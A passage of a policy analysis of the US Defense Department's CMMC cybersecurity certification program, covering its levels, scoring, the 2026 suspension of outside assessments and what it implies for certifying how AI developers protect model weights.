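Federal contract information is less sensitive than CUI and covers most nonpublic information that the government provides or a company creates under a contract. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker who keeps pursuing the same target, often on behalf of a state.

The process requirements applied separately to each of 17 subject areas, such as access control and incident response. Level 3 had three process requirements, so a company had to show 51 results in addition to its 130 practices. Level 5 had five, so the number of results would have been 85.

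A company received the lower of its practice level and its process level. Suppose a manufacturer had implemented all 130 practices for Level 3 but had never made a plan for maintaining its equipment securely. It would have been certified only at Level 2, which did not qualify it to handle CUI.

Every level, including Level 1, required an outside assessment. The assessor scored each item as met, not met or not applicable. A company with a single "not met" failed, even if it promised to fix the problem later.

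### What companies objected to

The department had already simplified the model once, cutting it from 380 practices in the earliest draft to 171 after receiving more than 2,500 comments. Companies told GAO that the result was still too much, especially for the small businesses that make up about three-quarters of defense contractors.

Cost was a major complaint. The department had estimated that a company would spend 420 hours of labor on a Level 3 assessment. One company told GAO that it had spent 3,600 hours on a DIBCAC assessment, which covered only about 83 percent of the Level 3 practices. This is one company's account, and GAO doesn't describe how the company counted its hours, but if a typical company needed anything close to that much time, the department's estimate was far too low.

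Companies also worried that the outcome would depend on the assessor. The official guides listed the types of evidence an assessor should consider but didn't explain how to judge it, so two assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Since one unmet item was enough to fail, a company could lose a contract over a single strict interpretation.

The ban on remediation plans made this worse. Contractors were used to listing their shortcomings in a "plan of action and milestones", with a deadline for fixing each one. One organization argued that companies couldn't manage their deficiencies properly without such plans. The department had reason to be wary, because a company with a plan can describe its security as adequate before finishing the work. But fewer than a quarter of assessed companies met every requirement, so the ban would have excluded most of them.

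### The 2021 revision

The department reviewed the program for several months and announced "CMMC 2.0" in November 2021. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) lists the main changes:

- Levels 2 and 4 disappeared, and the old Levels 1, 3 and 5 became roughly the new Levels 1, 2 and 3.
- All process requirements disappeared, as did the practices that the department had added to existing federal standards.
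- Companies could assess themselves at Level 1, and also at Level 2 if the contract was not a priority.
- Government assessors would handle Level 3.
- Companies could use remediation plans with enforceable deadlines, and the department could waive the requirements in selected cases.

The Department of Defense aimed, among other things, to simplify the standard, clarify the rules and concentrate outside assessments on the highest-priority programs, according to its *Strategic Direction for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2021). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise attributes the changes to concerns about complexity, the number of requirements and the cost of outside assessments.

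In *DOD Launches CMMC 2.0 Program*, Edwards (2021) reports that Jesse Salazar, a senior department official, predicted the new version would "dramatically strengthen" contractors' cybersecurity. But Federal News Network's *The Pentagon's new cybersecurity model is better* called it "still an incremental solution".

The department created CMMC because it couldn't rely on companies to judge their own compliance, but the revision lets many of them do so again. This is easier to defend at Level 1, where the information is less sensitive and the requirements are basic. At Level 2, a self-assessing company has to judge whether it meets 110 requirements, a task at which many contractors had failed. The revision also requires company leaders to affirm compliance every year, which gives a named executive a reason to ask questions before signing. The government can hold that executive responsible,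 but it still has no independent evidence that the company is secure.

### What the three levels require

The department made the three levels official in October 2024. The table follows the June 2026 text of the rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. According to the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026), outside assessment at Level 2 has been voluntary since the suspension of July 2026.

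| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The company or an authorized private assessor (C3PAO), every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, every three years, after a C3PAO has confirmed Level 2 |

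At all three levels, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

Level 1 includes measures such as identifying users, controlling physical access and updating protection against malicious software. It has the same content as the old Level 1, although the number of requirements fell from 17 to 15. The 2020 model followed NIST's numbering, which splits one of the 15 requirements into three: escorting visitors, logging physical access, and managing keys and similar devices.

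Level 2 has 110 requirements in 14 areas, from staff training to network protection. Each requirement has one or more objectives, and a company must satisfy every one that applies. Draft policies don't count as evidence.

Level 3 is for companies that are likely targets of advanced persistent threats. The department chose 24 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172, including a 24-hour security operations center, penetration tests at least once a year and active searches for intruders who have evaded other defenses. NIST had left some details for each organization to decide, and the department filled them in. For example, a Level 3 company needs an incident response team that can deploy within 24 hours. That is much easier for an assessor to check than RAND's vaguer requirements for security teams.

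### How the Level 2 score works

A company seeking Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases each deduction on how much damage the gap could do.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Likely effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on whether multifactor authentication or encryption is partly in place or absent |
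| 3 | 14 | A specific, confined effect |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect |
| No score possible | 1 | Without a current system security plan, the assessor can't complete the assessment |

If a company has a plan but meets none of the other 109 requirements, it loses 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points. Its score is 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible.

The score can therefore differ from the number of requirements met, although both have a maximum of 110. A company that meets 88 requirements scores 88 if the 22 it misses are worth one point each, but 0 if they are worth five points each.

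The DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* describes 88 out of 110 points as the minimum passing score, but that is enough only for conditional status. Final status requires all 110 points. A company with conditional status can win contracts while it fixes the remaining gaps, but the status expires if it doesn't fix them within 180 days.

A score of 88 doesn't guarantee conditional status. The remediation plan may include only one-point gaps, except for the three-point gap for encrypting CUI with a module that lacks FIPS validation. The plan also can't include any of six named requirements, even though five of them are worth only one point each.

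Suppose a machine shop has six ordinary one-point gaps and uses unvalidated encryption. It scores 110 − 6 − 3 = 101 and can receive conditional status. The table shows how other gaps would change the result.

| The shop's gaps | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary one-point gaps and unvalidated encryption | 101 | Yes |
| 19 ordinary one-point gaps and unvalidated encryption | 88 | Yes |
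| 20 ordinary one-point gaps and unvalidated encryption | 87 | No, the score is too low |
| Multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote users | 107 | No, the plan can't include this three-point gap |
| Visitors walk around without an escort | 109 | No, the plan can't include this requirement |
| No system security plan | None | No, the assessor can't complete the assessment |

A company whose only weakness is failing to escort visitors can't receive conditional Level 2 status, even though a company with 20 other weaknesses can. This is probably because all five of the excluded one-point requirements are also part of Level 1, which allows no gaps. Without the exclusion, a company could get conditional Level 2 status while failing Level 1.

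Sixty-three of the 110 requirements must be in place before a company can get conditional status. This makes the score much stricter than it looks, because a company can't make up for a dangerous gap by doing well on many small items.

A company can earn a perfect score of 110 points and still have some weaknesses. The assessor counts a requirement as met if the company has documented a lasting exception, along with any measures to reduce the risk. A temporary deficiency also counts as met if the company is making progress on a suitable plan to correct it. This could help a contractor that has patched a flaw in its encryption module and is waiting for a new FIPS certificate. However, two companies with perfect scores may not be equally secure.

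Level 3 scoring is simpler because each of the 24 additional requirements is worth one point. A company needs at least 20 points for conditional status. Seven of the 24 requirements, including the security operations center, must be in place from the start.

### Why the middle levels disappeared

Officials told GAO that they didn't expect any contract to require the old Level 2, because it was meant for companies moving from Level 1 to Level 3. A company could have paid for an outside assessment at Level 2 and still been eligible only for the contracts it could already get at Level 1.

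The reason for removing Level 4 is less clear, because the department didn't publish one separately. But Levels 4 and 5 had the same stated purpose, and officials had not finished defining either one. A program manager with especially sensitive CUI would have had to choose between two levels that differed by 15 practices and one process requirement, with no difference in the type of information or attacker to guide the choice.

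Each of the three remaining levels has a clearer use. A program manager can decide which level to require based on the information a contractor will handle.

Conditional status now partly replaces the old Level 2, since it gives a company credit for partial progress. However, it is only for companies that already meet nearly all the requirements, and they must meet the rest by a deadline. A small company moving from Level 1 to Level 2 still has to go from meeting 15 requirements to meeting most of the 110 before it gets any recognition.

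There is little evidence that the department dropped the process requirements because maturity proved too hard to assess. When it announced the revision, the only companies that had gone through a CMMC assessment were organizations that wanted to become assessors themselves. GAO did report complaints about inconsistent judgments, but these were about practices, most of which the department kept.

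Maturity might well have been difficult to assess. At Level 4, for example, a company had to "review and measure" its activities for effectiveness, and assessors could easily have disagreed about whether a short quarterly meeting was enough. But the department never found out how often assessors would disagree, or whether companies with mature processes had fewer breaches. GAO criticized the department at the time because it had no measures of whether CMMC reduced the risk to sensitive information.

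Dropping the process maturity requirements also removed a check meant to show whether a company would keep meeting the security requirements when staff left or work became hectic. An assessment can show that the company meets them this month. Lasting compliance matters even more for an AI developer whose systems change every week.

### Could RAND's levels shrink too?

RAND's five levels carry some of the same risk. A certificate at a given level is useful only if a customer, insurer or regulator would treat its holder differently from a company one level below. The Defense Department could use existing categories of government information to decide which CMMC level a contract needs. AI models have no equally settled categories, so it is hard to know which of RAND's levels anyone would require.

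SL1 is the most likely to go unused as a certificate for advanced models, because a buyer worried about stolen weights would probably want protection against more than amateurs. A regulator could still use it as a baseline for small developers, but self-assessment might be enough for that, as at CMMC Level 1. SL2 could become only a step toward SL3 if regulators decide that every model worth certifying needs at least SL3.

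SL4, like the old CMMC Level 4, is the second-highest of five levels, but there is a stronger case for keeping it. RAND defines SL4 and SL5 by different attackers, so a regulator could reasonably require protection against an ordinary state operation without requiring protection against one that a major power makes a top priority. And if SL5 remains out of reach, no developer will hold it, and SL4 will be the highest level that a developer can earn.

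A level that nobody requires can still help a developer plan, because moving from SL3 to SL5 could take years and the developer needs some idea of what to do first. The old CMMC Level 2 could have helped contractors plan in the same way if it had been offered as free guidance, without an outside assessment. A certification body for AI developers could therefore publish all five of RAND's levels but train assessors and issue certificates only for those that a contract or law requires.

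## What happened when CMMC reached defense contracts?

CMMC's self-assessment phase took effect on November 10, 2025. A later phase would have made outside assessment mandatory for many contractors, but the Department of Defense suspended it on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The department blamed the cost to small companies and a shortage of assessors. Both problems were real, but neither is a reason to trust contractors' assessments of themselves.

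### Two rules and four phases

CMMC needed two federal rules before it could affect a contract. The Department of Defense proposed the program rule (32 CFR Part 170) in December 2023 and published the final version on October 15, 2024. The contract rule of September 2025 changed the department's purchasing regulations so that contracting officers could require a CMMC level from bidders. By then, almost six years had passed since Congress ordered the department to create a framework.

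The contract rule started a rollout that GAO describes as lasting 36 months. The table shows the plan and what became of it.

| Phase | Planned start | Main addition to new contracts | After July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2 | In effect |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Certification by a C3PAO at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | On hold |
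| 4 | November 10, 2028 | CMMC in all contracts that involve the relevant information | On hold |

The certificate requirement would have started to appear in new solicitations from November 10, 2026, while existing contracts continued unchanged, so not every contractor would have needed a certificate by that date. This account comes from Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record from a company that sells compliance software.

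Some buyers adopted CMMC requirements early. By March 2026, parts of the Navy, the Air Force and the Army Corps of Engineers had put them into solicitations, some of which required outside assessment. In April, L3Harris's missile business asked subcontractors that receive CUI for proof of certification by July 30 if the government contract required certification.

### What the department suspended

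The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War (2026), announced that it was suspending Phase 2 and keeping every Phase 1 requirement. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the suspension in one of two memoranda issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments. They must also remove outside assessments from active solicitations, according to *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Existing contracts lose the outside assessment requirement at their next renewal option or administrative change.

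Contractors that hold CUI must still implement the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and post their scores in a government database. A senior official must still affirm compliance every year. The program rule has not been repealed, according to *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* by the accounting firm BDO. Companies can still pay for a C3PAO certificate if they want one.

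Davies gave a new task force 60 days to review the whole program and about 15 more to write its recommendations. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, the task force's leaders came from several of the department's offices, the White House and the Small Business Administration (SBA). The SBA was not a neutral reviewer, because it had supplied the cost figures behind the suspension.

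The department also asked contractors and assessors for comments. Five of its seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. In another part of the request, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced, the department asked whether companies' self-assessments had made their security more dynamic or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

More than 1,100 responses arrived, with over 10,000 pages of documents. Davies said more than half the respondents supported the pause and some level of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The sample was not representative, because companies that stood to save money had a strong reason to respond.

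By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The outline doesn't change any contract by itself, and the department would have to give contracting officers new instructions to bring back outside assessments. It would probably need new rules to change the levels themselves.

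### Would continuous checks be better?

Davies argued that an assessment shows only where a company stands on the day of the check, while attackers and networks keep changing. She thought security checks should be continuous and keep pace with the threat.

This criticism of a three-year certificate is fair. A contractor could pass in January, connect a badly protected server in March and still hold a valid certificate two years later. The annual affirmation is supposed to catch this, but the contractor makes that affirmation itself.

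The suspension doesn't fix the problem, because the department has replaced outside assessments with Level 2 self-assessments, which are also due only every three years. A continuous system might collect automatic reports on missing patches or new accounts. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the reports covered every system that held CUI, since a contractor could leave its least secure server out of the monitoring.

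Davies also complained that CMMC protects data but does nothing for the machines on a production line. An attacker who stops a factory from making missile parts can harm the military without stealing a file. According to Secureframe, the current rules cover this equipment only partly. Contractors must document and manage it, and assessors may spot-check it but don't test it against all 110 requirements. The gap is a good reason to add requirements for manufacturers, but it has little to do with who should check compliance.

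### What certification costs

According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the SBA estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. GAO cites the department's estimates for an assessment, which range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type.

The SBA's higher figure is about five times the department's highest, but the two probably measure different things. The department estimated the cost of the assessment, whereas the SBA estimated the cost of compliance, which presumably includes security work. Neither Troutman Pepper Locke nor Secureframe explains how the SBA reached its figures, and the law firm's wording, "can reach", suggests an expensive case rather than an average. The $593,800 is therefore weak evidence of what a typical machine shop would pay.

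The gap between the SBA's two figures is more useful. If they describe similar companies, outside assessment adds $205,200, or about 35 percent of the total. Companies would pay the other 65 percent even without an outside assessment, and much of it is probably the cost of meeting requirements that were in defense contracts before CMMC. A company that suddenly faces a large bill for those requirements may not have been complying before, although some of the money would also go to routine upkeep and paperwork.

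Compliance can still be a serious burden for small firms. Callye Keen, whose manufacturing company Davies visited that week, told reporters that he had to choose each year between new equipment, another engineer and compliance. The department said compliance costs were pushing innovative companies out of defense work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. That argument would be much stronger with a count of the companies that had left and how many of them blamed CMMC.

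Part of the cost comes from officials labeling CUI inconsistently. Large contractors often can't tell which subcontractors will handle it, so they impose the requirements on all of them. The SBA's advocacy office called uncertainty about CUI the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, wanted the department to improve its execution without postponing or weakening the requirements. Better labels would let some companies avoid certification because they never hold anything that requires it.

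The government could also pay part of the cost. A Senate defense bill would offer small companies grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments, with a total budget of $50 million, enough for 500 maximum-size grants. The bill had stalled by the end of the summer.

### How short of assessors was the program?

When the department published the program rule, it expected about 76,600 companies to need a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. By the end of March 2026, 1,074 companies had one, about 1.4 percent of the expected total, and 103 C3PAOs were authorized to assess the rest.

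Those firms would have struggled to meet demand. Renewing 76,600 certificates every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year, or nearly 250 for each C3PAO. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If they worked in teams of three and each team finished 25 assessments a year, the 211 teams would complete about 5,300, roughly a fifth of the number required. Faster work, smaller teams and the gradual rollout would help, but the program still needed several times as many assessors.

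*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports experts' view that the program needed thousands of assessors but had about 100. The lower number appears to be a count of firms, since several hundred individuals had already qualified. The experts were right that the shortage was large, but the comparison overstates it.

Scarcity also affects prices. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, backs the pause and attributes high prices partly to the small number of assessment firms. The coalition's members sell to the government and would benefit from cheaper assessments. But the explanation is plausible, because a company that needs a certificate to keep its main customer will pay a lot for one of the few available appointments.

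GAO had warned the department in March 2026 that it had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials said they had not assessed such risks because the causes were outside the department's control, and that senior officials could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if common, would defeat the purpose of verification. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks and suspended Phase 2 four months later.

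New assessors were also slow to arrive because each C3PAO had to pass a government assessment of its own network. In December, 14 organizations had passed but were waiting for authorization, and another 14 were waiting for the government to assess them. The requirement makes sense because a spy could learn from an assessor's files where many contractors are weak. But it meant that the number of private assessors could grow only as fast as a government office could assess them.

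### What a self-assessment is worth

After the suspension, assessors asked how the department would prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that this was "still something that we need to resolve". The accreditation body, the Cyber AB, defended the use of private assessors but supported cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. In *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026), Redspin, a company that helps contractors with assessments, proposed keeping independent checks for the riskiest data and contracts.

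These organizations depend on demand for assessments, so their support isn't surprising. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, also opposed loosening the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026). MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had less to gain. Government agencies had assessed its own networks under several sets of rules, and it still called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

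Several cases support the assessors. The clearest involves MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that worked for the Army and the Air Force. According to the Justice Department's March 2025 settlement announcement, the company reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its cybersecurity. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

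The consultant found what the self-assessment had missed or concealed, but the government didn't find out for 11 months. An outside check is therefore much more useful if the customer also gets the result. Under CMMC, a C3PAO enters its results in a government system.

The government did its own check on LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts. Assessors from DIBCAC scored it at −170, meaning it lost 280 of the 313 points a company can lose. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that, for almost four years, it had knowingly billed the Navy while failing to meet the contracts' security requirements.

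Both settlements arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The law firm Jenner & Block suggests in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that the suspension may increase contractors' exposure, because self-assessment is now the main form of verification.

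But the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to deter false scores. LOGZONE's settlement was smaller than the SBA's estimate for getting one small firm through outside certification. Suppose a dishonest company could avoid $388,600 of security costs by inventing its score, and expected to pay about as much as LOGZONE if the government found out. Honesty would be less expensive only if the chance of getting caught were above 77 percent. This crude calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and a damaged reputation, any of which could matter more than the settlement. Even so, few companies are likely to think their chance of getting caught is that high when they know how rarely the government checks.

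Court cases can't show how common false scores are, because the government doesn't sue companies that report honestly. The DIBCAC assessments in GAO's 2021 report are better evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the companies assessed could show that they met every requirement. But the assessments are several years old and don't distinguish dishonest companies from those that misunderstood the requirements.

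*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports survey findings that self-assessment scores have reached a record high while contractors question their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap between contractors' confidence and their ability to prove it, based on surveys from Kiteworks and CyberSheath. These surveys come from companies that sell security or compliance services to contractors, so they should carry less weight than government assessments.

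The department could get much better evidence during the suspension. It can still assess contractors directly, and DIBCAC no longer has to prepare for mandatory Level 3 assessments. If it assessed a few hundred contractors chosen at random and compared its scores with the ones they reported, it would learn how large the errors are and whether they are larger at small companies. It could then decide where outside assessment is worth the cost.

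A self-assessment has some value because it makes a company go through the requirements one by one. Some large customers accept it. Lockheed Martin, for example, lets suppliers skip a risk survey if they report Level 2 status, whether a C3PAO or the supplier did the assessment. This policy gives suppliers little reason to pay for a C3PAO assessment.

### Which of these problems would AI developers have?

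A certification regime for model weights would cover perhaps a handful of large developers instead of tens of thousands of suppliers, so some of the reasons for CMMC's suspension would not apply.

The fee would matter much less to AI developers. Even the SBA's $593,800 is under 1 percent of the cost of developing a $100 million model. Certification at SL3 or above would cost more than a CMMC assessment, but developers would probably worry more about delays to research than about the fee. They should also find it easier to tell what needs protection. A developer can say which files are weights, even if it has trouble finding every copy, while a machine shop may not know whether a drawing is CUI.

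Assessors could also be scarce for AI model weights, though for a different reason. If six developers each needed one assessment a year, a few teams could do the work, but their members would need to understand AI clusters, insider threats and the methods of state hackers. At SL4 and above, some would probably also need access to classified intelligence. Developers and intelligence agencies compete for the same people. The market would also be so small that an assessor could depend on one or two clients for most of its income, which would make it costly to fail them. A government team might be a better choice at SL4 and above, as it was at CMMC Level 3.

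Point-in-time checks would be a bigger problem for AI developers than for most defense suppliers, because AI developers' systems change faster. But an AI developer could afford automatic monitoring that a company with 20 employees could not.

Wealth wouldn't make self-assessment more reliable. A developer under pressure to release a model has at least as much reason as LOGZONE to give itself a generous score. The penalties might also be weaker, because the False Claims Act applies only when government money is involved. Punishing a developer that exaggerates its security to the public or private customers would require some other penalty, such as a fine under a law written for the purpose.

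The government could also find it harder to enforce the rules against AI developers. The department suspended Phase 2 partly because it feared losing suppliers when it wanted more of them. It can usually find another company to make a metal bracket, but it might have only three or four suppliers of the most capable AI models. If one of those developers failed an assessment shortly before an important contract, officials would face great pressure to waive the result.

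CMMC's repeated delays have also benefited contractors that waited. Companies that paid early for a certificate now compete for government contracts against others that only had to assess themselves. AI developers would notice this, and if they expected a deadline to slip, their cheapest strategy would be to postpone expensive security work until an assessment was imminent.

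## Should a weight-security certificate cover a product or a company?

A weight-security certificate should cover a defined part of the company that includes every system with usable weights and everything that controls access to those systems. A product certificate would miss the people who can copy the weights, and a certificate for the whole company would probably give too little scrutiny to the systems that hold them. The main difficulty is stopping developers from defining that part too narrowly.

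### What each kind of certificate holds fixed

A product certificate, such as one under Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3, names a version and a configuration. Thousands of customers can rely on the same certificate if they bought what the laboratory tested, but it provides almost no information about how anyone runs the product. If two companies install the same certified firewall and one never changes the factory password, the certificate is equally valid at both.

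An organizational certificate names a company, or part of one, and covers how its staff run their systems. Under CMMC, an assessor checks whether the company controls passwords and installs updates. The company can switch firewall brands and keep its certificate, although the assessment doesn't establish that either firewall is well made. CMMC fills this gap for encryption by requiring modules validated under a product scheme, FIPS 140, to protect CUI.

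Some schemes combine the two. A Common Criteria evaluation at EAL3 or above certifies a product, but the laboratory also examines security at the developer's premises, often by visiting them. Evaluators might check who can enter the room where engineers work on the source code. The certificate still names only the product, and the visit doesn't cover the places where customers will use it. That makes sense for a smart card, which is used away from the factory. Model weights mostly stay with the company that made them, so a thief would look for them at the development site.

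FedRAMP, the US program for cloud services that hold federal data, authorizes a running service. The authorization covers the service's software, the equipment it runs on and the staff who operate it, within a documented boundary. The provider can keep changing the service but must continue to report on its security. Another service from the same provider needs its own authorization. FedRAMP is probably the closest match among existing schemes to a system that serves an AI model to customers.

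### How a contractor shrinks its CMMC assessment

A defense contractor can meet CMMC Level 2 without securing its whole company to that level by confining CUI to an enclave, a separate set of systems. Only the enclave and whatever protects it are then assessed. The contractor proposes the boundary, much as a vendor writes a Security Target or sets the boundary of a cryptographic module, but it has to sort its equipment into five categories. DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) applies the same categories to self-assessments, so they still matter after the suspension of mandatory outside assessment. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical equivalent for model weights.

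| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor does at Level 2 | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | Assesses them against all the requirements | Servers that store or run the model |
| Security protection assets | People, technology and facilities that protect the assessed systems | Assesses them against the relevant requirements | The login system, the key server and their administrators |
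| Contractor risk managed assets | Equipment that could hold CUI but isn't supposed to | Reads the security plan and makes a limited check if something looks wrong | A laptop that could download weights, against company policy |
| Specialized assets | Equipment that can hold CUI but can't be fully secured, such as factory machinery | Reads the security plan | A prototype accelerator under test |
| Out-of-scope assets | Separated equipment that can't hold CUI and doesn't protect anything that does | Nothing, but the company must be ready to justify the exclusion | The cafeteria's payment system |

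An enclave can make a company much safer. Suppose all 200 employees of a manufacturer can open the shared drive that holds its missile drawings, but only 15 need them. The company moves the drawings to separate servers that only those 15 people can access, and deletes the old copies. A thief who takes over one of the other 185 accounts no longer gets the drawings, and the assessment costs less because it covers fewer systems.

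Suppose the manufacturer builds the same enclave but the 15 employees keep emailing drawings to the workshop. The company has a policy against this, so it classifies the workshop's computers as contractor risk managed assets. DoD doesn't require these computers to be physically or logically separated from the ones that hold CUI. If the paperwork is good enough and nothing raises questions, the assessor doesn't test them. Any limited check must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. The enclave has reduced what the assessor examines, even though the workshop's computers still receive the drawings.

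*CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identified specialized assets and contractor risk managed assets as categories that could reduce how much of a contractor gets assessed. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Scope* for Level 3, the top level, is stricter. It counts equipment that could hold CUI as a CUI asset, even if company policy is meant to keep CUI off it. A certificate for weights should use the Level 3 rule, because a company's download policy won't stop a thief who controls a laptop.

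An enclave can also fail through what it shares with the rest of the company. If the same administrator account controls both the enclave and the office network, an attacker who steals its password in the office can get into the enclave too. CMMC handles this fairly well because it counts administrators and login systems as security protection assets, and treats passwords, security logs and configuration data as information that needs protection. A contractor therefore can't exclude its login system from the assessment just because it never handles technical drawings.

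DoD's treatment of remote screens is more doubtful. An employee can work in the enclave through a virtual desktop, which sends images to a laptop and receives keystrokes and mouse movements. DoD puts the laptop out of scope if it can't do anything else with CUI, but malicious software on it could take screenshots of every drawing the employee opens.

Weights are harder to steal this way because nobody can read a terabyte off a screen, but a program could still extract them. If an attacker ran code inside the enclave that turned the weight file into a stream of images, a video connection of 20 megabits per second could carry a terabyte to the laptop in under five days. A weight-security certificate could leave such laptops out of scope only if the enclave also restricted which programs could read the weights and how much data could leave.

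CMMC's rules for changes would suit AI developers better than those for cryptographic modules. A contractor needs a new assessment after a significant change to its architecture or boundary, such as a merger or a network expansion. It can add or remove equipment inside the boundary without a new assessment, as long as it follows its existing security plan. Under similar rules, an AI developer could add servers to a certified cluster every week, but would probably need a new assessment for a new data center. Between assessments, the only evidence of compliance is the company's own annual affirmation.

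### Scope under ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Private companies more often show customers an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, and both leave the company a lot of freedom over scope. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which part of its business the certificate covers, lists the security controls it has chosen, and explains any it has left out. An AI developer could get a certificate for "customer support and billing at the Dublin office" and truthfully put the ISO 27001 logo on its website, even though no auditor had checked how it protects its model weights.

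SOC 2 is a US reporting framework in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The company's managers describe the system to be examined and can leave out the controls at a supplier, such as a cloud provider, in which case a reader also needs the supplier's report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Type 2 is therefore better evidence of lasting compliance than an assessment on a single day, but only for the system the managers described.

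CMMC gives contractors less room to choose what is assessed because the government sets the scope by where the information is. Any equipment that holds CUI is included. The same principle would work for weights. A certification body could require the boundary to include every usable copy of every model above a certain capability, and the developer would have to show that it had found them all.

### Which certificate would reach each copy?

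Copies of a model's weights exist in several places. The table shows what each kind of certificate would cover, assuming an honest developer and a competent assessor.

| Location | Product certificate | Enclave certificate | Company certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Only components, such as encryption modules | Yes, if the boundary includes them | Yes, but probably by sampling |
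| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training | Only the encryption of stored files | Yes, if all the storage is inside | Only if the company knows where they are |
| Inference fleets, the servers that run models for users | Much of the standard server design | Yes | Yes, but probably by sampling |
| Cloud partners | The same components, wherever installed | Only if the boundary crosses into the partner's systems | Only the developer's side |
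| Researchers' workspaces | Very little | Only if researchers work inside the enclave | Yes, but probably by sampling |
| Customers' own sites | A sealed server that runs the model | No | No |

Checkpoints are easy to overlook because a training program creates them automatically. A 90-day training run that saves a copy of the weights every six hours produces 360 copies. The developer may delete most of them, but the last few could be nearly as valuable as the finished model. An enclave certificate would therefore have to cover the training cluster, the storage system and the rules for deleting old copies.

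Sampling is a poor way to find a stray copy of the weights. If a company has 1,000 places where someone could have stored weights, one of them contains a forgotten copy, and an auditor checks 25 at random, the auditor has a 2.5 percent chance of finding it. A company certificate would formally cover that copy, but the auditor would almost certainly miss it. An enclave certificate has the same problem unless the assessor also searches outside the enclave for copies that shouldn't be there. That search takes less work than a full company assessment, because software can look for very large files and unusual transfers, and nobody has to check every laptop's password rules.

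The product approach works best at customers' sites, where the developer doesn't control the staff or the building. A sealed server with confidential computing could protect the weights the same way at every site, and a laboratory would need to evaluate the design only once. The evaluation would still depend on assumptions about physical access, which a customer is in a good position to violate.

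A weight-security scheme needs a rule for dividing responsibility between developers and their cloud partners, and it should copy CMMC's. Under CMMC, a cloud provider that handles CUI must meet FedRAMP requirements, and any other outside provider that handles CUI needs an assessment. The provider gives the contractor a list of which security requirements each of them will meet, and the assessor examines the contractor's share. Without such a rule, the developer might assume that the cloud company vets the technicians who can touch the servers, while the cloud company assumes that the developer's encryption makes vetting unnecessary.

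Researchers' workspaces are the most awkward case. RAND's SL2 already requires the company to keep weights off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rules out whole categories of attack on staff devices. But researchers need to run experiments on the weights. If the enclave is slow or inconvenient, they have reason to ask for exceptions, and each exception moves a copy of the weights or a program outside the boundary.

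### An enclave fits weights but not ideas

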